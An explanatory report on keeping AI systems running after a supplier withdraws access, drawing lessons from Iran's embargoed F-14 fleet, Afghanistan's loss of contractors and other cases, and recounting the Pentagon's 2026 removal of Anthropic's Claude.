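# Operating AI systems you cannot retrain, patch or audit after the supplier withdraws

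## What an AI supplier does, and what stops when it withdraws

Most organisations that depend on an AI model did not train it and could not train another. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable models, and ministries, armies, hospitals and banks rent those models or install copies of them. Supplier withdrawal means the end of access, updates or support. The supplier may choose it, a government may order it, the customer may expel the supplier, or the supplier may go bankrupt. Armed forces have long faced a similar problem in keeping foreign aircraft flying after the makers stopped sending parts. An AI model differs because its central component is a file, which never wears out but can become unsuitable as the world around it changes.

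### The parts of a working system

The file holds the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions on enormous amounts of text, images or other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but hardly anyone can interpret them. A programmer can usually trace a fault in a payroll program to a particular line, but there is no such line when a model misreads a certain kind of invoice, because its behaviour comes from the combined effect of a great many numbers.

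A model's weights run on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do the model's arithmetic. A large model needs several of them working together. Serving software runs the weights on these chips. It includes the chip maker's drivers, mathematical libraries, and a program that loads the weights, queues requests and turns the numerical results back into text. Most suppliers also add filters, which are rules or smaller models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. Many systems also use connected data, the documents and databases they look up while answering, so a model trained a year ago can still work from this morning's stock list. The system also depends on the people who maintain it and remember why somebody chose a particular setting.

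A hospital might use a model to draft discharge letters. A doctor's request passes through a filter, the system fetches the patient's record, the serving software sends both to the accelerators, and a second filter checks the draft before it reaches the doctor. Staff will notice if the accelerators fail, because the letters stop, but if the link to the patient records fails, the system may keep producing letters that are wrong.

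Different companies often supply different parts of an AI system, so a customer can stop depending on one supplier and still depend on another. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI sell to governments that want more control over their AI. It concludes that these products often rearrange dependence on the five companies without removing it. For instance, a country that builds everything on Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to a rival chip maker.

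### What the supplier goes on doing after delivery

Suppliers produce new versions of a model by retraining it, which means running the training process again with newer or corrected data to produce new weights. A customer cannot retrain a supplier's closed model alone because it lacks the training data, the training programs and usually the computing power. A competent customer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, if it holds the weights in a form it can alter. A customer without such weights has to use the supplier's fine-tuning service, which it loses when the supplier withdraws.

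Patching means repairing a newly found weakness without replacing the whole system. The weakness may be in the serving software or in the model itself. A security hole in the software is an ordinary bug, so someone corrects the code and the customer installs the correction. If the code is public, an outsider can write the correction as well as the supplier can. A weakness in the model, such as a form of words that leads it to ignore its restrictions, cannot be fixed by correcting code. The supplier has to train the weakness away in a later version or adjust a filter to catch the wording. A customer can add its own filter, but the supplier's early warnings are harder to replace, because a supplier with thousands of customers hears of a new trick from whichever of them meets it first.

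Monitoring for misuse has the same limit. Any operator that runs the system itself can record and review requests, and has to do so from the first day if the model is on a disconnected network. But it sees only its own users' requests, while a supplier that hosts many customers can spot patterns across their accounts.

Customers can take over evaluation, which means testing how well the model does its job, more fully than any of the supplier's other tasks. Evaluation needs a set of cases with known answers and somebody to score the results, and the customer probably knows better than the supplier what a good discharge letter looks like. An audit requires more, because someone able to report the result independently must examine the model for errors, weaknesses and hidden behaviour. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers may miss behaviour that appears on rare inputs. With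 the weights, the auditor can also study the model's internal calculations. The training data and training records usually stay with the supplier, and without them it is often impossible to say why a model behaves as it does.

Small customers may feel the loss of technical help before that of the other services. The supplier's staff know which driver works with which version of the serving software. A customer can hire or train people with this knowledge, but doing so takes time.

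A model that still runs after all of this stops is a frozen model, meaning one that no longer receives new versions or fixes. Withdrawal doesn't change the model's file, so the model handles the same questions as well as it did before. However, the questions people ask it and the attacks against it change over time.

### Three arrangements

How much an operator keeps depends mainly on who holds the weights and who controls the machines that run them.

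With hosted access, the model runs on computers belonging to the supplier or a cloud company, and the customer reaches it over a network. The supplier can close the account in minutes.

Delivered weights are a closed model installed in the customer's own or a contractor's secured system, where the supplier cannot reach it. The Canadian company Cohere sells its models this way. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, reported its chief executive as saying that customers receive the model and the software to run it, and can use machines with no internet connection. The chief executive also said that Cohere has no remote access and cannot revoke the service. This is the seller's own account, and a buyer would want to check it by disconnecting the machines and seeing whether the model keeps running over time.

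Anyone may download, keep and usually modify the weights of an open-weight model. Nvidia, for example, offers its open-weight Nemotron models to governments that want to build on local data. The publisher can stop releasing new versions but cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

| The day after withdrawal | Run it? | Test it? | Fine-tune it? | Inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
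| Hosted access | No | No; only saved answers remain | No | No |
| Delivered weights | Yes, while the machines work and no licence key expires | Yes, with questions and answers | Only if the supplier left the weights in a form the customer can alter | In part at best: the supplier may have encrypted the weights, and it keeps the training data |
| Open-weight model, on the operator's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, with accelerators and skilled staff | Yes for the weights; often not for the training data |

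The last row applies only to an operator that has downloaded the model. Many organisations use open-weight models through a cloud company. If that company withdraws, the first row describes their situation until they have set up a copy elsewhere.

Marketing obscures the difference between the first two rows. Meinhardt and colleagues sort "sovereign" clouds by who operates them. In the loosest kind, the American company still runs everything and adds controls on top. For example, Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access, which makes the data unreadable to Microsoft. These keys protect the data but can't keep the service running. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that American law still applies to them. In a second kind, a local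 company operates the cloud on American technology. S3NS, controlled by the French group Thales, does this with Google's technology. Only the disconnected kind, which runs on the customer's premises or in a secure facility, comes close to delivered weights, and even there Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how complete the separation is.

A country can still depend on its AI supplier when the data centre is on its own soil. By June 2026 OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under way in its OpenAI for Countries programme, about half of them linked to its Stargate data-centre project. The partners get models adapted to their languages and data that stays in the country, but they cannot retrain the models independently, or inspect or modify the underlying systems.

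### Why suppliers withdraw

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-biggest refinery and is 49.13 percent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within ten days two software suppliers had withdrawn. They supplied Nayara with ordinary business software, not AI models, but the case shows how two kinds of supply arrangement fail, because one supplier ran a hosted service and the other supported software that Nayara had installed.

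Microsoft's service was the hosted one. Employees lost their official email and the company data they needed for daily work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), and Nayara turned to the Indian firm Rediff so that staff could write to each other. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), the company protested that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data and tools despite "fully paid-up licences". Nayara sued, and by 30 July Microsoft had restored everything. The Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr* (2025) then closed the case and left all the parties' contentions open, so nobody has ruled on whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the service.

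The German company SAP had licensed business software that Nayara ran itself, and on 24 July it suspended support. The support agreement had covered an online portal, patches, licence keys and expert help, according to the judge in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* (Bansal, 2025). The software seems to have kept working, because Nayara complained largely about being unable to maintain it. Nayara could not install the updates for a new Indian tax regime that took effect on 22 September 2025. It also asked the court for the keys it needed to install the software on new hardware and to change the code. If an AI supplier delivers a model's weights in a package tied to such keys, the model may run today but fail to start on a replacement server.

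The installed software survived the withdrawal better, but its support took far longer to come back. Bansal refused an urgent order in September 2025, after SAP's lawyers argued that its Indian subsidiary belonged to a German group and that helping Nayara would expose it to criminal penalties in Germany. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported that the court directed SAP to resume support in an interim order on 21 September 2026, about fourteen months after the cut-off. The court had earlier said that going without support risked system failures, security vulnerabilities and critical bugs. Nayara's filing, quoted in Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*, also cited "operational downtime", though this is a litigant's account of its own injuries.

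Sanctions can also cut one person off from a system that keeps running for everyone else. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. That May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* quotes a spokesperson describing a process "that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". These accounts are compatible, since the court kept its service when Khan lost his. It remains unclear who disconnected him, and neither Microsoft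 nor the court would explain. The Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that the court confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft Office with the German open-source package OpenDesk, but was still working with Microsoft in 2026.

A supplier can withdraw without any government being involved. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places such as China, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic's main reasons were that such owners can face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, and that customers might use its models to train competitors. Under this rule a firm in Singapore can lose access because of who bought its shares, even if it uses the model just as it did before.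 Cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party also cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

A supplier can also withdraw services because it objects to how a customer uses them. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In a review that began in August 2025, Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of a newspaper report that the Israeli military stored data from mass surveillance of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft used its own business records and did not open the customer's files, so keeping the data confidential would not have prevented the withdrawal.

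AI models are most often withdrawn because suppliers retire old versions to free computing power for new ones, usually with notice. In April 2025 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice, in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, that it would switch off their access to GPT-4.5 Preview on 14 July. Those developers still had a supplier and a successor model, but had to test their whole applications again on the successor. The two largest AI cases so far had other causes. In one, a customer, the Pentagon, removed Anthropic's Claude. In the other, the American government issued an order in June 2026 restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos.

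Insolvency is the least predictable cause, because the outcome depends on whether someone buys the business. With a buyer, a hosted service may keep running, though its customers may have little say in who the new owner is or what happens to their stored data. If nobody buys it, hosted access ends when the supplier can no longer pay for computing. A customer with delivered weights would still have a working model, but no company to ask for a fix or a new licence key.

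## How armed forces kept embargoed foreign equipment working

Embargoed weapons show what an abandoned system is like after ten years or more, which the AI and software withdrawals of the past few years are too recent to show. Iran kept an American fighter, the F-14 Tomcat, in service for more than four decades after the United States stopped supporting it.

### Iran loses its supplier

The American company Grumman built the F-14 for the US Navy around a powerful radar and a long-range missile, the Phoenix. Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, then Iran's ruler, wanted the aircraft to stop Soviet spy planes from crossing his country. In 1974 he arranged to buy 80 of them and 633 Phoenix missiles for $2 billion, according to Air & Space's *Persian Cats*, which draws on interviews with Iranian aircrew. Seventy-nine of the aircraft had arrived when the 1979 revolution overthrew him. According to Michigan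 Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga*, the sale included American training and ten years of spare parts, so Iran began its isolation with large stocks of them. Nearly all of Iran's combat aircraft, about 500 according to Jennings's *Iranian fighter capabilities*, came from the United States.

Twenty-seven of Iran's F-14 pilots also left the country in 1979. One pilot who stayed told Air & Space that many technicians went with the Americans, and that the new regime jailed some of those who remained and murdered several. Before leaving, technicians from Hughes, which made the Phoenix missile, sabotaged 16 of them. Iran later repaired them with parts stolen from the US Navy.

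By the spring of 1980, American intelligence expected that few, if any, of Iran's F-14s would be airworthy after the end of the year. The CIA's *Iran* (1980), a secret memorandum, counted 76 of the aircraft and reported that the air force was already stripping many of them. Only three pilots had completed the full combat course. The analysts could not tell how many F-14s still flew, but they added that parking the aircraft would not preserve them, because disuse causes faults in complicated electronics.

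This forecast projected the decline of an air force whose government hardly wanted the aircraft and had discussed selling them back. After Iraq invaded in September 1980, the regime released at least one F-14 pilot from jail and brought back others it had purged to train new crews. Technicians took parts from grounded F-14s and had about a dozen ready to fight within days, according to the military-affairs site Trench Art.

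### Counting the aircraft that could fly

Outsiders had to estimate how many of Iran's F-14s still worked. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) relied on overhead images and counted an aircraft as operational if it seemed capable of flight. It put the number of operational F-14s at 14 to 20 at the end of 1983. A broader CIA assessment later in 1984, *Iran's Air Force*, put the number at 15 out of 70.

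Other sources give higher figures. Air & Space reports that Iran first tried to keep some 60 F-14s operational, and was down to 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. The CIA's method could miss aircraft in covered shelters, because the analysts assumed these were out of service unless they saw activity nearby. StrategyPage's *Iranian F-14s Fly Again* (2008) says 25 F-14s flew over Tehran during a celebration in 1985. If so, the CIA's figure was probably low, although an air force can get more aircraft ready for one flyover than it can keep in combat. Air & Space's figure of 40 may be high, because the same article says about 40 percent of the fleet was combat-ready on average, or 28 of 70 aircraft.

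Later figures are no more reliable. The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) cites a Flight Global survey that listed around 24 F-14s in service, though not all of them could necessarily fly on a given day. On 16 June 2025 Israel bombed two at Mehrabad airport in Tehran, and *Iran F-14 Fleet Update* (2025) judged that neither was flyable. Tom Cooper, an Austrian analyst of Middle Eastern air forces, told Michigan Public that Iran had only about 10 working F-14s when a wider war began on 28 February 2026.

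Israel then said it had destroyed several Iranian F-14s on the ground. Gunn (2026), in *How Iran got the F-14 Tomcat and kept it flying for decades*, concludes from satellite pictures and strike footage that this was probably the end of the fleet. Cooper is sceptical because he recognised some of the targets as wooden decoys that had stood in the same place for years.

| Date | F-14s left | Working | Source of the estimate |
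|---|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 76 | 30 | CIA, assuming that 40 percent were ready |
| September 1980, first days of war | 77 | About 12 | Air & Space |
| December 1983 | Not given | 14 to 20 | CIA, from images |
| July 1984 | 70 | 15 | CIA |
| 1984 | Not given | 40 | Air & Space |
| 1986 | Not given | 25 | Air & Space |
| 1988 | 68 | 34, but only two with working radar | Trench Art |
| 2002 | Not given | 25 | Iran's government, in StrategyPage |
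| 2019 | Not given | About 24 in service | Flight Global, in The National Interest |
| June 2025 | About 48 | About 12 | Trench Art |
| February 2026 | Not given | About 10 | Cooper, in Michigan Public |

### How cannibalization works, and where it stops

Iran's main method was cannibalization, taking working parts from some units to keep others running. This works very well at first because grounded aircraft rarely all lack the same part. If ten grounded fighters each need a single, different part, mechanics can repair nine of them with parts from the tenth.

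Over time, the aircraft come to lack the same parts, because the parts that fail most often fail on every aircraft. The donor aircraft therefore run out of exactly what the others need. If a fleet has *w* working examples of an essential part and each aircraft needs *n* of them, the fleet can have at most *w*/*n* complete aircraft. The part with the lowest *w*/*n* sets the limit. In an invented example, 70 F-14s have 60 good engines between them. Each aircraft needs two, so at most 30 can fly, however many other spare parts there are. If a tenth of the engines fail for good each year and nobody replaces them, about 29 remain after seven years, enough for 14 aircraft.

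Iran had come close to this limit by 1984. More than 150 of its fighters, two-thirds of the inventory, were out of service, and the CIA reported that most of these had been stripped of nearly all their useful parts. The worst shortages were in avionics (aircraft electronics), engine components, flight controls and radar.

A fleet can last longer if its owner accepts aircraft that only partly work. The CIA saw the number of operational Iranian aircraft rise slightly in the second half of 1983, though its analysts had expected a fall. They speculated that Iran had become better at stripping derelict aircraft for parts, or was flying more aircraft with some of their equipment not working. In 1988, half of the surviving F-14s could fly, but almost none had a working radar, which was the main reason for owning an F-14. Anyone who counted only airworthy aircraft would have thought the fleet was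 in much better shape than in 1984.

Cannibalization also takes skilled labour. A mechanic has to remove a part from one aircraft and fit it to another, and the first aircraft then needs more work before it can fly again. The article in Air & Space attributes the shrinking fleet to heavy flying and too few qualified mechanics, rather than to the lack of spare parts that is commonly blamed. The CIA gave more weight to parts, but its analysts also reported that some 120 foreign technicians performed or supervised the most difficult maintenance. The accounts are compatible, because a shortage of parts creates more work for mechanics, and Iran had driven many of its mechanics away.

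### Making parts and smuggling them

How easily Iran could replace a part depended largely on who else used it. It could buy tyres and seats without much trouble, and it could get parts for its Boeing 707 and 747 military transports by re-registering the aircraft as civilian and buying on the airline market. According to the CIA, F-14 parts were almost impossible to obtain because they came only from the United States.

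Local manufacture helped Iran less than its announcements of self-sufficiency suggested. In the early 1980s Iran Aircraft Industries, the state repair company, tried to make engine parts for the F-4, an older American fighter, but had little success even with help from Swiss and Filipino technicians. More than twenty years later, CBS News reported, Stephen Bogni, who ran investigations of arms exports for the US immigration and customs agency, said that Iran could produce only about 15 percent of the F-14's parts itself. Engine parts are hard to copy because an engineer can measure a turbine blade to a fraction of a millimetre and still not know how the maker cast and heat-treated the alloy to survive inside a running engine.

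Shortages of small consumable parts also put equipment out of use. The Phoenix missile needs a thermal battery, which powers it for a single flight. Iran ran short of these batteries and had to stop using the missile in 1986, according to Air & Space.

Iran sometimes did better by fitting different weapons. From 1981 Iran Aircraft Industries overhauled the F-14s and adapted them to carry two other American missiles, the Sparrow and the Sidewinder. Engineers also worked out how to launch the HAWK, an American surface-to-air missile, from an aircraft.

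The rest had to come through smugglers. According to The National Interest, Multicore, a company in California, made 399 payments to brokers of military parts between 1995 and its exposure. The payments totaled $2.26 million, an average of less than $6,000 each, so most of the purchases seem to have been small. Multicore shipped the parts mainly through Singapore. In another case, customs officers at Heathrow found oxygen cylinders for F-14s on their way to Tehran. Iran Watch's *HMRC Foils Plot to Provide Restricted Military Equipment to Iran's F-14 Force* (2009) reports that the smugglers found their supplies on eBay and that a court jailed three men for a total of ten years.

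The US military was itself a source of parts, through its surplus sales. Investigators confiscated parts that Multicore had bought from a Pentagon surplus office and returned them to that office. According to the Arms Control Association, another company, allegedly Iranian, bought them again in 2005. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, reported in *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007) that the surplus office had sold about 1,400 items usable on the F-14 that February because it had failed to update an automated list of controlled parts.

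The United States eventually destroyed much of the supply of F-14 parts. After the Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, contractors shredded many of them instead of storing them in the desert. In 2008 Congress banned all trade in F-14 parts with Iran. *Tomcat and Mouse* (Salisbury, 2017) finds that cases about parts for Iran's American fighters made up a relatively large share of all US export-control enforcement over almost four decades. Smuggling kept some aircraft flying, but the United States kept spending money to stop it.

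The Iran-Contra affair probably did little or nothing for Iran's F-14s, although many accounts list it as another source of supply. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran weapons to win the release of American hostages in Lebanon. Trench Art says the deliveries reportedly included Phoenix missiles and bomb racks for the F-14, but the official records do not support this. In a declassified answer about the 1986 transfers, the Department of Defense listed 2,008 TOW anti-tank missiles and 218 kinds of repair part for the HAWK's ground equipment. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Iran-Contra Affairs* covers all seven shipments, including those from Israeli stocks, and mentions only TOW missiles, HAWK missiles and HAWK parts.

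Iran's experience shows how bad a secret supplier can be. It received 18 HAWK missiles in November 1985 and found that they carried Israeli markings and could not reach the altitudes it expected. Iran fired one as a test and sent back the other 17, and it later discovered that the sellers had overcharged it for other equipment. American stocks were also limited, and for 36 of the 218 kinds of HAWK part, the sale used up between half and all of what the Army had on hand.

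### What Iran got for its effort

Iran ordered 633 Phoenix missiles but never received them all. Air & Space says 284 had arrived by late 1978, including 10 for training, whereas Trench Art gives 284 as the number ordered. Farzin Nadimi, a researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, told Michigan Public that Iran fired almost all of its missiles during the war. The shortage of batteries would have made any that remained useless.

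The number of Iraqi aircraft that the F-14s shot down is even less certain. StrategyPage gives more than 80, Gunn more than 100, and Michigan Public cites estimates above 160. Trench Art reports about 200 claims, of which Iran's air force could confirm 64. Even the confirmed figure may be unreliable, because according to Air & Space, people repeatedly tampered with the air force's records for political, religious and personal reasons.

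There is more agreement about how Iran used the aircraft. It saved them for defending its most important sites, above all the oil terminal on Khark Island. According to Air & Space, one or two F-14s could make an Iraqi formation turn back. But the CIA judged in 1984 that Iran's air force as a whole had become a minor factor in the war. A small stock of irreplaceable equipment can protect a few places for years if its owner uses it sparingly, but Iran could no longer use its air force for the offensive operations the shah had bought it for.

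### The Afghan air force loses its mechanics

Unlike Iran, Afghanistan had a supplier that was still willing to send parts, but that supplier withdrew the people who fitted them. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog, warned the Pentagon about this in January 2021 in a classified report, which it published in 2022 as *Afghan Air Forces*. Afghan mechanics did 95 percent of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter they had known for decades, but foreign contractors did all of it on the newer American Black Hawk. On paper, the Afghan air force had 152 people in Black Hawk maintenance posts, but American advisers later said it had no Black Hawk mechanics.

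The United States had chosen this dependence mostly for reasons unrelated to maintenance. After Russia annexed Crimea, American officials did not want to keep buying Russian helicopters, and spare parts for them were hard to get. Advisers had expected Afghans to maintain the Mi-17 without help by 2019. The change to Black Hawks delayed the air force's expected self-sufficiency until at least 2030, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

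SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2021) records that as the Americans left, the number of maintenance contractors, not counting those for the Mi-17, fell from 409 in April 2021 to 101 in June. It also records that the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent in June. No Afghan held either of the two higher mechanic's qualifications for the Black Hawk. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were grounded within months.

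The missing contractors explain only part of the fall. The air force was also flying every type of aircraft at least 25 percent beyond its recommended maintenance intervals, because American air support had largely ended. Afghanistan had more than enough qualified mechanics for the AC-208, a light attack aircraft, but its readiness still dropped from 93 to 63 percent in the same weeks.

The contractors had also run the database of military supplies, and after they left, Afghan officials had almost no access to it. A former official told SIGAR that the interior ministry had the supplies it needed but didn't know where they were. An operator of an AI system could similarly lose its records of settings, versions and past faults if the supplier's engineers maintained them.

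Once the contractors began to leave, Afghan personnel took formal responsibility for equipment and attended work and classes more often. American advisers credited this with delaying the decline they had predicted. The Taliban took the country in August 2021, so nobody knows whether the Afghan air force would have stabilized at a lower level of operation, as Iran's did.

### China's factories and Russia's airlines

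China was in a much better position than either country when it lost its supplier. Soviet engineers had spent the 1950s helping it build factories for Soviet aircraft, and had given it drawings, tools and training. Moscow recalled its advisers in the summer of 1960 and left many projects unfinished. China then built its own versions of the MiG-19 fighter and the Tu-16 bomber. It also built the MiG-21, which the Soviet Union had licensed when relations briefly improved in 1961, without handing over complete documents.

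Even with this help, the work took years. A Chinese factory had assembled a Tu-16 from Soviet components in 1959, but the first one made in China flew only at the end of 1968. The Chinese MiG-21 first flew in 1966. China could eventually build new aircraft and change the design, which Iran never could with the F-14. The Chinese air force still flies modernised descendants of the Tu-16.

Russian airlines are a commercial example. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying them with parts and technical support in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The airlines had hundreds of Western jets, many of which belonged to foreign leasing companies that wanted them back. They kept most of these jets flying as Iran had, by stripping some aircraft for parts and buying other parts through intermediaries abroad. The newest engines caused the most problems. The airline S7 parked many of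 its recent Airbus jets because it could not get their Pratt & Whitney engines serviced.

Unlike an air force at war, an airline can't decide for itself that its aircraft are safe. Bermuda, where many of the jets leased to Russian airlines were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness in March 2022 because it could no longer oversee their safety. The Russian government then moved the aircraft onto its own register and relaxed its maintenance rules. This made the flights legal in Russia, but the leasing companies could still try to seize the aircraft abroad. A bank or hospital with a frozen AI model may also have a regulator to satisfy, and can't rely on its government to relax the rules.

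### Equipment that needs fresh data

Equipment in perfect repair can still become outdated. In 1984 the CIA noted that the US Navy's F-14s already had better equipment than Iran's for telling friend from foe. By 2026, according to Ward Carroll, a retired US Navy officer who flew in the aircraft, an F-14 would have had no chance against a modern American fighter. The F-14 took decades to become this outdated, but equipment that depends on data about a changing enemy ages much faster.

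The F-35, an American stealth fighter that many allied countries fly, uses mission data files, which work as reference libraries. When the aircraft's sensors pick up a radar signal, its computers compare the signal with the file to identify the radar, judge how dangerous it is and work out how to avoid it. If an enemy introduces a new radar or alters the signals of an old one, somebody has to record the new signals, add them to the file and test the result. Much of this work takes place at an American air base in Florida, where partner countries also have staff. A country cut off from the base could load its last file and still fly. The aircraft would recognise old threats but might misidentify new ones, possibly without any warning to the pilot.

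In early 2025 people began to confuse this dependence with a rumoured "kill switch" in the F-35, which would let the United States disable a foreign customer's aircraft by remote command. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied the rumour, and there is no public evidence that a switch exists. Some politicians who used the idea meant a slower method. The Danish lawmaker Rasmus Jarlov, quoted by National Security Journal, argued that the United States could disable the jets by ending the supply of spare parts. Iran's experience partly supports him, since an embargo grounded most of its F-14s. But the decline was gradual, and a fleet with spare parts in store would have time to look for other sources.

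Ukraine came closer to a real test. European countries had given it F-16 fighters with jammers, which send out signals to confuse enemy radar. A jammer also needs a library, because it has to recognise a radar to choose the right signal against it. A US Air Force squadron had reprogrammed the jammers for Ukraine in 2024, using data from Denmark and Norway. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and news reports said that its support for the jammers had stopped too. The jammers could still use their last set of data, which would have become less useful as Russia changed its radars. American aid resumed after about a week, too soon to show how quickly the protection would have faded.

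### What carries over to AI

The F-14 is a good guide to maintaining an AI system's hardware but a poor guide to preserving its model. Accelerators fail one at a time, and an operator can move working ones between servers, as Iran moved engines between aircraft, until too few are left to run the model. Copies of the weights are identical to the original, so an operator who keeps several in separate places is unlikely ever to lose the model. Weights are more like a mission data file, which a customer can keep forever but which describes the world as it was at the last update. A data file is easier to update, though, because its maintainers can add an entry for each new radar, whereas changing a model's weights takes further training.

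Reverse engineering a pump means working out how to make another one, but an operator that holds an AI model's weights can already make as many copies as it likes. It can't produce the supplier's next version, because the weights don't reveal the training data and methods behind them, much as a turbine blade doesn't reveal its heat treatment. An operator that has lost even the weights might train a new model on saved answers from the old one (distillation), but the result would be a different model with faults of its own.

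| | Embargoed aircraft | AI system without its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What wears out | Engines, radars, batteries | Accelerators and other server hardware |
| Cannibalization | Works until the donors run out of the scarcest part | Works for compatible chips; unnecessary for weights, which copy perfectly |
| What goes stale | Libraries of enemy signals | The model, and the filters that catch known attacks |
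| Reverse engineering | Can reproduce some parts; engines are among the hardest | Cannot recover the training data and methods, so a rebuilt model is a different model |
| Smuggling | Brings in parts, slowly and at high prices | Can bring in chips, but not the supplier's knowledge of new faults |
| People | A shortage of mechanics can ground aircraft that have parts | A shortage of engineers can stop a system whose chips and weights are intact |

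## Two interruptions of AI supply in 2026

Iran had decades to learn how to run its aircraft without the manufacturer. Customers had far less time in the two largest interruptions of AI supply so far, which both began in 2026 and involved Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In the first, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. In the second, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer within hours.

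### How the Pentagon came to expel its supplier

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits over Claude's removal, describes this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

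The relationship broke down over what the Pentagon could use Claude for. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

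On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude both as too dangerous to use and as too important to lose, and Lin later counted this inconsistency against the government.

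Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no legal basis. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

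### Removing Claude

Most civilian agencies had no transition period. The day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on the shared AI service it runs for the government. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. The agency responsible for American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used Claude. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department was looking for tasks that relied on Claude and told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

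The Pentagon had more time, but its job was harder because both its own systems and its contractors' products used Claude. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, but re-validation, which means testing a replacement before using it for real work, takes much longer. A different model may answer the same requests differently, so testers have to repeat their work on every task that matters. Security reviewers must also approve the new model and the software around it.

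One estimate was that recertifying a replacement would take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the Pentagon had allowed. Counting from the March order, replacements would have been certified between March and September 2027, 6 to 12 months after the deadline. The estimate is consistent with the 18 months Anthropic's own vetting took, although a rival that already had its clearances could skip the vetting. In the meantime, some tasks went back to manual work.

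Reports from October 2026 conflicted on whether Maven still used Claude. Maven, built by the contractor Palantir, helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. If Claude was still in use, the Pentagon had missed its own removal deadline by a month or more on one of its most important AI systems. If engineers had already replaced Claude, they had done so in about seven months, much faster than the shortest estimate, and the amount of testing they had skipped would matter a great deal.

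The removal was also narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that government lawyers told the California court contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them to stop. The removal therefore didn't extend to everything Claude had helped to make.

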